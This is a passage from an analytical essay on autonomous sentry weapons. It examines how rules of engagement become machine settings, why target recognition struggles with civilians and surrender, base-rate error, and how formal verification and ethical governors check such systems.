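Limits on place and time are the rules of engagement that carry over best into machine settings. According to Work, the US military has deliberately restricted where and when its autonomous weapons may attack, and which classes of target. These limits help only if they are narrow enough. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a flying weapon meant to hunt for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its target library. It could search 62 square miles after flying out 70 miles, and a larger area if the targets were closer. It passed its tests, but the Defense Department never fielded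 it because leaders feared that it would hit the wrong target, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew.

Identification rules lose much more when they are turned into machine settings. Rule 31A in the Sanremo handbook requires shooters to identify a target by visual means, and a note adds that binoculars, telescopes and periscopes count. Other rules list thermal imaging and electro-optical sensors as separate means of identification. Read literally, rule 31A would therefore bar the gun from firing on what its cameras detect, and arguably bar an operator from firing on a target seen only on a screen. Drafters could instead choose rule 31C, which lets them require any combination of means. They would then have to decide which combination is good enough at night, and the handbook contains no guidance on that.

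The setting for force has to cover the end of an engagement as well as the start. Cole and colleagues' model card for soldiers allows no more force than is necessary to neutralise the threat. A soldier who sees a man drop his rifle can stop firing. The gun needs a condition for stopping, perhaps that the track no longer moves, and a wounded man crawling toward help would fail it. (Recognising surrender is harder still.)

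An order to report doubts loses some of its meaning when it becomes a setting in a machine. An officer might tell a human guard to wake him if something seems odd. A programmer can approximate that order by having the software give each detection a confidence score and alert the operator whenever the score falls below a threshold. But the score can be high when the software is wrong, and a situation can be odd for reasons other than a low score.

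### Four arrivals

Put the gun in automatic mode, with an operator who does nothing.

An armed patrol of six soldiers from the other side crosses the ditch at 23:00. The warning plays. They advance about five metres, drop flat behind a low bank and set up a machine gun aimed at the post. The sentry gun doesn't fire, because its settings require an advance of ten metres and the soldiers have stopped. The officer included the condition "if they keep coming" to spare people who heed the warning, and didn't think of soldiers who stop in order to shoot.

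At 05:30 a shepherd follows a stray ewe over the ditch with her staff on her shoulder. She hears a voice but can't make out the words over the wind, and she covers more than 20 metres before the timer runs out. The software classifies the staff as a long object, and the gun fires. Without the staff, she would not have met the seventh condition, and the gun would not have fired. Nor would it have fired after 06:00, unless she had reached the wire. The officer meant the rule to cover people who look dangerous, and any guard with binoculars and a little light would have seen that she was not a threat.

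A pickup comes over the bridge at 50 kilometres an hour, ignores the warning and crosses the 200 metres in a little over 14 seconds. The gun can't fire until 20 seconds have passed, and by then the truck is through the wire and outside the area where the settings allow fire. The delay gives people on foot a fair chance to turn round, but it also lets through a truck bomb, the threat the officer most wanted to stop. The gun would respond in the same way to a truck taking a woman in labour to the nearest hospital.

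The last arrival is one of the post's own soldiers. He lost his radio and its beacon when his patrol scattered, and he comes back alone at 02:00 with his rifle slung. He understands the warning but assumes he has been recognised, so he shouts his name and keeps walking. The gun fires because it receives no beacon signal. The officer chose the setting to protect the army's own people, but it doesn't cover those without a working radio. The soldier would have lived if he had stood still, though he might have had to wait there until six.

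Operator approval would help in only two of these cases. The operator would see the shepherd and the returning soldier on screen, each with a request to fire, and might refuse if alert. The robot would send no request for the patrol or the pickup, because other conditions had already failed. An operator who was watching could still take over the gun and fire in self-defence. Human soldiers likewise keep the right of self-defence when their ROE are drafted too narrowly.

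The conditions can be changed, but each change puts someone new at risk. With a five-second delay for vehicles, the gun could stop the truck bomb, but it would also shoot a driver who was slow to brake. If the gun were allowed to fire on anyone carrying a long object, even someone who wasn't advancing, it could fire on the patrol, but also on a shepherd who had stopped to listen. Weapons tight would spare the shepherd and probably the soldier, but it would let most attackers through.

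### Aegis, where captains write the conditions

The US Navy has practised this kind of translation for decades with Aegis, the combat system that links a warship's radar to its missiles. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how a computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons by following what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which are written before any threat appears and set the conditions under which the system acts. A military specification for ships' manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

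Aegis has four settings for firing weapons. In Manual, the crew direct each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and an operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the work, but someone must still take a positive action before a missile launches. Only Auto-Special lets the ship fire by itself at threats that meet the parameters, while the crew watch and can intervene.

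Each statement can apply a different setting to a different threat. A captain might use Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. An Aegis crew would have written at least two statements for the border post, but the post has a single list for walkers, trucks and soldiers. A delay that suited people on foot therefore let the pickup through.

Captain Galluch, who had 18 years' experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he took command of the USS Ramage, explained the process to Scharre. A ship's doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, starts writing doctrine statements months before a deployment. The board considers the expected missions, the intelligence and the region, so a ship bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf.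 It recommends a set of statements to the captain, who approves it.

The crew then group the statements into packages. Non-saturation doctrine is for times when they can evaluate each threat carefully. Saturation doctrine is for an attack too large for the ten or twelve people on watch to handle, and Galluch grouped his so that one button would activate all of it. He and his crew checked beforehand how the statements overlapped. When a crew reach the region, they first run the doctrine with the weapons disabled to check whether local traffic would set it off in peacetime. This is safe because no voltage can reach the missiles until someone turns the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch.

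Only the captain can activate weapons doctrine, though the captain may delegate this in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Captains expect to use doctrine rarely. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with doctrine inactive, provided it was tested and ready.

The captain had a crew demonstrate the Aegis settings in a simulator. A manual shot took under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the tactical action officer turning the key, and he turned it back at once. On a final run, the crew destroyed a simulated missile in flight after the computer had launched it. This was a proud captain's demonstration for a visitor, so it shows Aegis practice at its best. Still, if a practised crew can fire that quickly by hand, automatic fire is worth its risks only when many threats arrive together,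 which few border posts will ever face.

*Army of None* contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators in 2003 chose among a few modes that designers had written years earlier. In Scharre's view, Aegis doctrine captures the intent of the captain who will have to live with the results. That is an advantage because the officer at the border post knows about the shepherds and the bridge, while a programmer at the factory doesn't. But as the four arrivals showed, the officer also has to foresee how the conditions will work together.

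Explicit conditions can also be better than human judgment. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. The airliner was flying its normal route and transmitting an identification signal, and Scharre argues that Aegis would not have fired at it under well-written doctrine. Work blames overload and thinks that better automation for combining the data might have prevented the disaster.

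They are probably right about the airliner. But the conditions that would have saved it depend on a system of transponders and known routes that aviation built for the purpose, and shepherds have no such system. An incoming cruise missile also looks and moves very little like anything a civilian owns, whereas a shepherd's staff looks much like a rifle on a thermal camera.

Still, the officer could borrow from Aegis practice. One statement could cover people on foot and always require an operator's approval. For vehicles, the post could put a barrier across the bridge, one of the measures Cole and colleagues suggest for finding out what someone intends. A driver who rams a barrier gives much stronger evidence of intent than one who fails to hear a loudspeaker, and a machine can detect the difference. With the gun unloaded, the crew could also walk across the strip with sticks and rifles to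 see which of them it would have shot.

### A checklist for commanders

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Deveraux (2026) wants ground commanders to do this kind of planning as a matter of policy. He complains that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons covers their development in detail but gives little guidance on their use. He found the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in the short document. His proposals include a checklist that a commander's staff would have to work through before using such a weapon.

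The checklist begins with the area in which the weapon may engage and how long it may run without human contact. The border order defines the area, but it sets only an end date, with no limit on time without contact. If someone cuts the cable on 2 November while the gun is in automatic mode, the eight conditions still allow it to fire until the 30th. The staff would have to add a ninth condition, perhaps that the gun drops to watch mode after ten minutes without a signal from the operator.

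Deveraux also proposes that commanders narrow the permitted targets according to the weapon and the phase of the operation, as artillery staffs already do. At the post, this could mean allowing only vehicles as targets during the ceasefire and adding people on foot if fighting resumed. Finally, the staff would have to record its tactical reason for using an autonomous weapon at all, such as poor communications, a lack of air support or an emergency. His examples don't include a tired night guard, and the staff at this post might have no tactical reason to record for automatic fire.

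His framework treats release authority, the power to approve the weapon's use, separately. He would vary it by region and by weapon, as the Army already does with long-range missiles and scatterable mines. A joint task force or division would control the most controversial systems, those operating deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release the less controversial ones. He warns against keeping release authority with the Secretary or a combatant commander, since that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one.

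Deveraux argues that if a trained and certified staff plans a lawful engagement properly, the planning itself supplies the human judgment that US policy requires. But even if a certified staff filled in the area, duration, targets and reason, and a battalion commander signed the plan, the gun would still shoot the shepherd if the plan allowed fire at people on foot. The checklist requires the staff to set limits on the gun, but it would catch more mistakes if it also required them to test those limits against a list of likely arrivals before anyone signed.

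## Whom the machine must not shoot

The people likely to arrive at the border post include some whom nobody may shoot. Most of these are civilians taking no part in the fighting. The rest are enemy soldiers who have been captured, are too badly hurt to defend themselves, or have clearly shown that they want to surrender. These soldiers lose their protection if they resume fighting or try to escape. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target isn't one of these protected people, as the British disarmament group Article 36 noted in *Targeting people* (2019).

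Defectors are harder to classify. A refugee who crosses the ditch is a civilian throughout, but a soldier who deserts across it remains an enemy soldier until he makes it clear to the person or machine watching the ditch that he is surrendering.

### Why a target profile might never be enough

Many critics of autonomous weapons believe that no setting could protect all these people. Spelled out, their argument goes like this:

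1. Whether someone is protected depends on the context and on what that person intends.
2. A machine's sensors record only how people look, sound and move.
3. A protected person and an attacker can look, sound and move alike.
4. A target profile is a set of sensor readings, so no target profile can reliably tell them apart.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, gives many examples of how identifying a legitimate target depends on context. A machine hunting for armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even if it identifies a rifle correctly, the person carrying it may be a peacekeeper, or a man from a district where men carry rifles as a matter of honour. A badly wounded soldier who has lost his unit and never had a chance to surrender can look just like a soldier lying in ambush. People often tell such cases apart by knowing how others behave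 in different circumstances.

Surrender involves intention more directly. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow identifies three intentions in it. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third intention is necessary because a surrender, like a promise, takes effect by being made, and from that moment the enemy can no longer lawfully kill him.

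Some soldiers pretend to surrender, which is a war crime when they do it to attack. If a gun never fired at people with raised hands, attackers could walk up to it with their hands raised. Software designed to detect false surrenders would have to determine whether a signal was sincere, which Sparrow considers much harder than recognising the signal.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because a human guard also has only looks, sounds and movements to go on, and infers the rest. The critics therefore need to show that people can make this inference and machines can't. But Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't recognise surrender, and predicted only that it would be difficult for perhaps several decades. He based this partly on how poor computer vision was in 2015, and it has improved considerably since then.

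The part about context has held up better, because even a better camera would miss much of the context. A guard at the border post may know, for example, that the shepherd's ewes got out on Tuesday, or that soldiers in the unit opposite have started to desert.

Membership of an army isn't visible in this way either. Paul Kahn (2015) argues in *War Between Corporate Subjects* that a combatant's acts are not his alone, because the parties to a war are states. On this view, a conscript is a target because of his tie to a state. His civilian brother has no such tie, though he may look and dress the same. Uniforms are meant to show the tie, but they are hard to see at night.

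The strongest version of the critics' claim is that there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant. Leonard Kahn (2022) discusses this claim in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. He accepts that today's fairly crude machines may fail to separate combatants from others, and that using them can therefore be wrong. He denies that this is evidence about later machines. He seems right, but an officer has to write orders that suit the machines available now.

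### Surrender without mind-reading

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, disputes the claim that protection depends on hidden intentions. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so he must make it clear rather than leave his enemies to guess. He can drop his weapon and raise his hands, wave a white flag, or call out. These acts also leave him less able to fight. A machine would only need to recognise the act. The law also says to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a cautious machine could hold its fire until somebody used a weapon.

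Wood's reply on surrender is good, and Sparrow's own analysis supports it. If people who surrender try to make the signal impossible to miss, they also make it easier for cameras to detect. But as Sparrow observes, signals differ between armies and between kinds of unit. Wood also states that machines can reliably recognise these gestures and that some existing systems already do. The SGR-A1 reportedly has such a feature, but we cannot infer from this how often the feature fails.

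A soldier surrendering at a border usually has to walk toward the people he is surrendering to, but the sixth condition in the border order makes an advance of ten metres after the warning a reason to fire. The order does not mention raised hands, so a deserter with a rifle slung on his back would meet every condition for firing even if he was surrendering properly.

On the wounded, Wood relies on a rule from one of the Nuremberg trials that soldiers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot making repeated passes over a trench can't tell who is already out of the fight and isn't legally expected to, but an infantryman in the trench often can. A sentry gun resembles the infantryman because it stands still, can watch a motionless man for an hour, and has soldiers a few hundred metres behind it who could go and look. It would be hard to claim that better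 information wasn't reasonably available.

Wood also describes an imaginary drone sent into an enemy headquarters. It recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so its owners expect it to kill three to five civilians. A bomb would kill all five to ten civilians in the building. Wood argues that using the drone would be lawful, and in fact required, because the attack is aimed at the headquarters and the drone does less harm than the bomb.

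That defence doesn't apply to a sentry gun at a fence. There is no headquarters to attack in the strip between the ditch and the wire, so when the gun fires at a shepherd, the shepherd is the only target. And the alternative to using the gun is posting a guard with binoculars, not dropping a bomb.

### Whether everyone in a closed zone is an enemy

An army can try to avoid these difficulties by placing the gun where civilians have no reason to be. Sparrow thinks confining autonomous weapons to a carefully drawn "kill box" could greatly reduce the risk of unlawful attacks, and mentions areas that civilians have been warned to leave as a more controversial case. This approach works well under the sea. The SGR-A1 is reportedly programmed on the same basis to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy.

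In *The Enemy Penetrates the Border*, Paul Kahn (2015) writes that crossing the border makes someone an enemy, even if he does relatively little damage. Kahn is describing how states imagine war, and he may well be right about that. But a sentry order based on that view would reverse the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian.

A warning sign can help an army show that it took precautions, and it may make a person who walks past it a trespasser, but it doesn't make that person a lawful target. That depends on who the person is and what they do, and the army can't change either by putting up a sign. People may walk past a sign because they missed it in the dark, couldn't read it, or were fleeing something they thought was worse.

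South Korean farmers live in the southern half of the DMZ, in the village of Daeseong-dong, so the DMZ is a poor example of an empty zone. Sparrow points out that even a zone without civilians can contain people who want to surrender. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier got over the fences near the east coast undetected and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to surrender. A gun set to treat everyone there as an enemy could have shot him before he reached the door.

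Keeping civilians away from a sentry post reduces the danger to them, and a fence that stops shepherds and their sheep would save more lives than a sign would. But a fence doesn't justify setting the robot to treat a person's presence inside it as proof that they are a legitimate target.

### Two attackers in a thousand

Even a very accurate machine will mostly flag harmless people if attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 people approach a border post in a year, and 2 of them are attackers. If the machine flags 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 10 harmless people and 2 attackers.

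On average, it will flag 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 attackers, nearly always both of them, and 0.01 × 998 = 9.98 people who aren't attackers. About 10 of the 12 or so people flagged in the year will be harmless. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is 1.98 ÷ 11.96, or about one in six.

The software flags 99% of attackers, so a seller could truthfully call it 99% accurate. But whoever decides to shoot needs to know the chance that a flagged person is an attacker, which depends heavily on how many attackers there are. In the table, the software stays the same and only the number of attackers changes.

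| Attackers among 1,000 people | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 9.98 | 17% |
| 20 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 67% |
| 200 | 198 | 8 | 96% |

A gun that performed very well in a month of heavy assaults could therefore be wrong five times out of six in a quiet year, even with the same software. Test results from an exercise in which half the people approaching play attackers would be of little use for predicting how the gun would perform during a ceasefire.

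The false alarm rate at the quiet post would have to fall from 1% to about 0.2% for even half of the people flagged there to be attackers. Having the software look again would help less than one might hope. If it mistakes a shepherd's staff for a rifle in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, because the staff will look much the same.

The effect of these errors depends on the firing mode. In warning mode, about ten harmless people a year hear a recorded warning. In automatic mode, the gun may shoot them. In operator-approved mode, the operator has to look at about one picture a month.

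### Errors outside the laboratory

The 1% figure is invented, and there is little public evidence for a real one. Sellers tend to quote accuracy on collections of images, and armies seldom publish field results. Much of what outsiders know about camera software that detects weapons among ordinary people comes from American schools.

In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps. Security staff checked the picture and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know it had been cancelled and passed it on. Armed police then handcuffed the boy. In January 2025, software from the same company had missed a pistol at a school in Nashville, where a student killed a classmate and then himself. Officials said the cameras hadn't had a clear enough view of the gun.

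These cases show that current products make both kinds of error, at distances much shorter than the 200 metres of dark field at the post. They don't give an error rate, which would require a count of the harmless people the cameras correctly ignored. The Baltimore case also shows that human checking can fail to protect someone even when the reviewers are right.

New York's police reported better results from a 2024 trial of weapon scanners in the subway, though the comparison is loose because the scanners use electromagnetic sensors, not cameras. In 2,749 scans they gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. That is a false-alarm rate of a little over 4%, and about one alarm in eleven led to a weapon. The conditions were also easier than a sentry robot's, since people walked through the scanners one at a time, at arm's length and in full view.

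The gap is wider for surrender. No army or manufacturer seems to have published how often its machine recognises raised hands in rain, at night, from behind, or when one arm is broken. Until one does, an officer has no basis for assuming any particular error rate, least of all one as low as 1%.

### Taking people off the target list

The simplest remedy is to forbid the machine to fire at people by itself. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) would ban this in all cases. When there is time for a human to react, it would also have defensive systems delay firing until safety requires an automatic response. The Bullfrog's maker claims to follow a rule similar to the ban.

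Sparrow discusses related proposals by John Canning, an American engineer, who would let autonomous weapons attack only other unmanned machines, forces that are firing, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people holding them. Canning imagined robots that cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow objects that a shot powerful enough to wreck a gun can easily kill its crew. And if the machine attacks only those who are firing, enemy troops will learn to stop firing when it is near. They could then move past it safely, which would be a serious failure for a sentry.

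A rule against shooting people also has to cover people inside vehicles. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier, Oh Chong-song, drove a jeep at speed toward the Joint Security Area, where the two sides' guards face each other. The jeep got stuck just short of the dividing line. He ran across it while his comrades shot at him, and he collapsed, badly wounded, on the southern side. South Korean soldiers crawled out and dragged him to safety.

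If the jeep had crossed the bridge at the border post instead of getting stuck, a gun set to fire only at vehicles, as Deveraux's checklist might have it during a ceasefire, would have treated it as a target. The gun would not have targeted the same man a few seconds later, when he was on foot. The best evidence that he was defecting was that his own side was trying to kill him, and nobody would have thought to put that in a target profile.

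So the rule also needs to exclude occupied vehicles, which leaves drones, missiles and little else as targets. An army expecting truck bombs would lose real protection, though a barrier and an operator would restore much of it. This reply depends less than the others on claims about what the machine can recognise.

### Signals that a machine could read

If machines can't recognize the existing signals of surrender, soldiers could use new ones. Sparrow considers a "surrender beacon", a radio device that would send an internationally agreed signal. It might suit ships, aircraft and tanks, but he doubts that every infantryman would carry one and thinks it wildly implausible that insurgents would.

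A beacon would also solve the problem only if it became the sole way to surrender to a machine, because otherwise the machine would still have to recognise white flags and raised hands. But if the beacon were the sole way, a soldier whose beacon broke could not surrender. Roughly the same thing happened to the post's own soldier when he lost his radio.

In 2022 Ukraine issued a video telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to drones, and some have since followed instructions that drones dropped or broadcast, or have held up written messages to the drones' cameras, according to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots in the Kharkiv region.

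*Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) describes a video of such a surrender in the Pokrovsk area. Three men leave a shelter with their hands up, walk toward a robot armed with a machine gun, take off their equipment and lie down. One is bleeding. The robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, released the video in January 2026, and nobody has independently verified it. The company's head of research, Oleg Fedorishin, told *Business Insider* that he was a little surprised and that it wasn't the only such case. He suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby.

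*Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports a much larger claim, again from the Ukrainian side, about an operation that used robots dropped behind Russian lines. The robots were remote-controlled, according to *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026).

These men surrendered to people who were watching through a robot's camera. The Pokrovsk robot had software to help it find targets, but a human operator controlled it remotely. The cases are fairly good evidence that soldiers can show on camera that they want to surrender, but they provide no evidence that software can understand them.

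Fedorishin, however, points to an advantage of machines. A soldier who pretends to surrender may blow up the people who come to collect him, but if a robot comes instead, the worst outcome is that he destroys the robot. A robot can therefore treat a doubtful surrender as real. At the border post, this would mean letting a man with raised hands come right up to the wire, as long as the wire is far enough from anyone he could hurt.

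When a soldier surrenders to a sentry robot, somebody must come and take him prisoner. Sparrow worries about machines operating far from any troops, because soldiers could surrender to one, wait until it left, and in some circumstances be entitled to fight again. Each side might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick. A sentry gun with a manned post behind it largely avoids this problem.

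The people who need the signal also have to know it. Ukraine could reach enemy soldiers with its video because they had telephones. A North Korean conscript who decides to cross the DMZ will probably know only the signals that everybody knows, so the gun would have to recognise those.

### Comparison with human guards

Human soldiers miss surrenders too, and sometimes ignore them. On 15 December 2023, in Gaza City, Israeli soldiers killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The men had taken off their shirts, and one carried a stick with a white cloth. According to the army's inquiry, a soldier saw them as a threat and opened fire. Two died at once. The third fled into a building and called for help in Hebrew, and the battalion commander ordered his men to stop shooting. When the man came out again, a soldier who hadn't heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

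A machine that recognised a white cloth and bare chests might have held its fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could outdo soldiers in this way, since they can accept more risk before firing and don't get frightened or angry. But the commander stopped the shooting because of a voice in Hebrew, the kind of clue people use without having planned to. A machine set to treat every man in that district as an enemy would also have fired.

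How good a machine has to be depends on what one compares it with. Sparrow sets out three standards in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*:

- what soldiers actually achieve, mistakes and negligence included;
- what soldiers would achieve if they made every reasonable effort;
- near perfection, because a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all.

Arkin defends the lowest of these standards. The argument for it is that fewer people die. Sparrow replies in *Robots and Respect* that someone who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse it by pointing out that other soldiers usually kill three. He does not settle which standard is right.

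Leonard Kahn takes the comparison further than Arkin does. He imagines an officer who must take a position using either a company of soldiers likely to harm non-combatants or futuristic machines that very accurately distinguish non-combatants from combatants. He thinks the officer may use the machines, and must use them if taking the position would also prevent atrocities. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn fellow supporters of a ban that if machines ever become that good, critics who object only that machines cannot make this distinction will have lost their argument.

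As a philosopher, Kahn can assume how accurate his machines are, but an army would have to measure it. It would have to compare the machines with guards working at the same post with the same cameras, and test both on the people who actually come there. It would also have to test the same gun with an operator who looks at each of the twelve people it flags in a year, an option Kahn's officer doesn't have.

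## How the orders are checked

A maker that calls a sentry gun "verified" may mean one of three things: that the written rules are consistent and complete, giving exactly one answer in every case; that the software obeys the rules; or that a gun that obeys the rules does what its commander wants. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another. The gun at the border post, for example, obeyed all eight of its conditions but still did not do what its commander wanted when it shot the shepherd.

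*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) distinguishes verification, which checks that a product meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended purpose. A sentry gun verified against a wrong specification will reliably do the wrong thing.

### Rules that don't fit together

Staff can check the rules before anyone writes software. Each of the eight conditions at the border post is either true or false, which makes 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The order allows fire in one of them and withholds it in the other 255. It is logically consistent and complete, yet it failed with all four arrivals. Its completeness covers only those eight conditions, which don't include whether someone has raised their hands.

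When a robot has several rules, they can contradict each other. "Never fire toward the road" and "fire on any vehicle that rams the barrier" both sound sensible, but they conflict if the barrier is on the road. A program that tries every combination will find the conflict, but a person has to decide which rule takes priority.

Conditions can also combine into a rule that nobody wrote. At the post, the gun could fire only at vehicles doing more than 30 kilometres an hour, and only 20 seconds after the warning began. A vehicle doing more than 36 kilometres an hour crosses the 200-metre strip in less than 20 seconds, so among vehicles moving at a steady speed, the gun could fire only at those doing between 30 and 36. An officer could have learned this before the pickup arrived by using a checking program to find which vehicles the gun could fire at.

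### Checking one rule in every case

Model checking is a way of testing a rule against everything a system could do, instead of a sample of what it does. Take the rule "never fire unless the gun has given a warning and ten seconds have passed". In logic it becomes:

always (fire → (warned and clock ≥ 10))

The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true as well. "Always" comes from temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The check then goes like this:

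1. An engineer describes the gun as a set of possible states. Suppose at most two people can be in the strip, each either present or absent. The warning clock is off or reads from 0 to 10, with 10 standing for anything longer. The gun is idle, firing at the first person or firing at the second. That makes 2 × 2 × 12 × 3 = 144 states.
2. The engineer lists the steps that lead from one state to another. Someone enters or leaves, the recording plays, a second passes, the gun fires.
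3. Starting with an empty strip and an idle gun, the program follows every possible step to every state it can reach, until it finds no new ones.
4. In each state where the gun is firing, the program checks that a warning has played and that the clock reads 10. If one state fails, the program prints the steps that led there.

Now suppose the programmer made the recording play when the strip stops being empty, and made the clock reset only when it is empty again. The check passes, because the gun never fires before the clock reaches 10. But consider this sequence:

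| Time | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ali enters and the recording plays | 0 |
| 8 seconds | Ben enters and Ali walks back out | 8 |
| 10 seconds | The gun fires at Ben | 10 |

The gun has given a warning and ten seconds have passed, so its behaviour satisfies the rule, but Ben never heard the warning. The engineer has to rewrite the rule so that it concerns the person the gun is firing at, and add a separate clock to the model for each person. That raises the number of states to 20,736, which a computer can still check easily, and this time the program finds the sequence in the table.

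The method's main strength is that it can find cases a tester might never think of, such as one man leaving as another arrives. The example also shows a weakness, because the program found nothing wrong until somebody noticed that the English sentence was ambiguous.

A gun with a dead battery would pass both versions of the check. Engineers therefore add rules about what must happen, such as "whenever someone enters, the operator eventually gets an alert". *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes logics that put a deadline on "eventually". An army would want a deadline, because without one, an alert that arrived the next morning would satisfy the rule.

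The engineer's model may also differ from the real program. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes an alternative in which the tool works through every path the real program can take. This is typically much slower, but *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends a tool of this kind for robots because it examines the code the robot will run, and does so beforehand, without slowing the robot down.

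Both approaches suit software made of explicit rules. Luckcuck warns that neural networks are much harder to inspect, and he would confine them to jobs such as vision, where explicit rules work badly. On a sentry gun, proof could then cover the decision software but little of the software that distinguishes a staff from a rifle.

### The Rules of the Air

Aviation was a good field for testing the method because regulators had already written down how a pilot must behave. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues asked whether model checking could help certify unmanned aircraft for civil airspace. They built a model of a basic control system and used SPIN, a model-checking program, to check it against part of the British Rules of the Air. They then built a more advanced system to check.

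The Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and Sogokon and colleagues think putting them all into logic would be impractical. Webster's team chose three passages. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right if there is a danger of collision. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission.

The rule about taxiing has the same form as the rule about warnings and is easy to express in logic. The head-on rule is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as a danger of collision. Another group had the same problem with a German traffic rule that forbids drivers to endanger anyone behind them when pulling out to overtake. The researchers had to define "endanger" precisely, a step they called concretisation. Sogokon and colleagues add that some rules cannot be translated into logic at all,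 such as those that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do.

Rules of engagement (ROE) contain many terms like "hostile intent". Choosing a number to replace such a term is a legal decision, which a programmer will make by default unless a legal adviser makes it first.

According to Sogokon and colleagues, Webster's results depend on the logic meaning the same as the regulation and on the model behaving like the aircraft. The model checker cannot establish either condition. The three passages therefore show that the method works on small pieces of real regulations, with people vouching for the translation.

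### The least bad place to land

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) examines how an unmanned aircraft should choose in such a case. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the system, Ethan. A planning program proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as a rule of the air or the duty to avoid a particular kind of collision. A separate decision program then compares the labels.

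The decision program needs the principles ranked from most to least serious. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that must land in an empty field, in a field crossed by power lines, or on a public road. The researchers checked every combination of available plans and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would choose the road only if no empty field was available.

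In general, the program picked a plan that violated a principle only when all the other plans were worse according to the ranking that people had supplied. The check on the road and the field is also valuable because it compares the ranking with a concrete case about which people already have an opinion, so it can reveal flaws in a ranking that seemed fine in the abstract.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that the method assumes a single, foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The objection about context is fair, since the program can weigh only principles that somebody thought to list. The objection about plans is hard to reconcile with Ethan, whose whole job was to choose among several.

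A more serious limit is that the proof does not check the labels. If the planning program labels a road as an empty field, the decision program will choose the road and the proof will still hold. Fisher, who worked on both aircraft studies, said in a 2015 talk that such a proof covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines could behave better than soldiers, proposed a separate component called an ethical governor to keep an armed robot within the law. The rest of the software proposes an action, and the governor blocks it if it violates any of a list of coded constraints. Nallur explains that constraints, unlike most rules, state what must not happen. If the constraints are coded correctly, the robot can never reach a forbidden state, and the governor can report which constraint stopped it.

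A separate governor can also be small, and an inspector can examine it without having to understand the rest of the robot.

Arkin's group tested the governor in simulated missions. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because a constraint protected the site. But the simulation supplied the facts that the site was a cemetery and the people were fighters, so the result shows only that the blocking works when the robot has the right facts.

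On a real sentry gun, the governor would depend on the same cameras and recognition software as the program it was checking. If that software mistook the shepherd's staff for a rifle, the shot would violate no constraint and the governor would allow it. Adding a different kind of sensor would help a little, provided it didn't make the same mistakes.

Nallur adds that some principles are very hard to turn into constraints. He names distinction, which separates military targets from civilian ones, and proportionality, which weighs the harm of an attack against its military value. In his view, no known governor could judge whether a response was proportionate. Computer vision and language models have improved greatly since he wrote that, but a program that judges such things would be harder to check than a short list of coded constraints.

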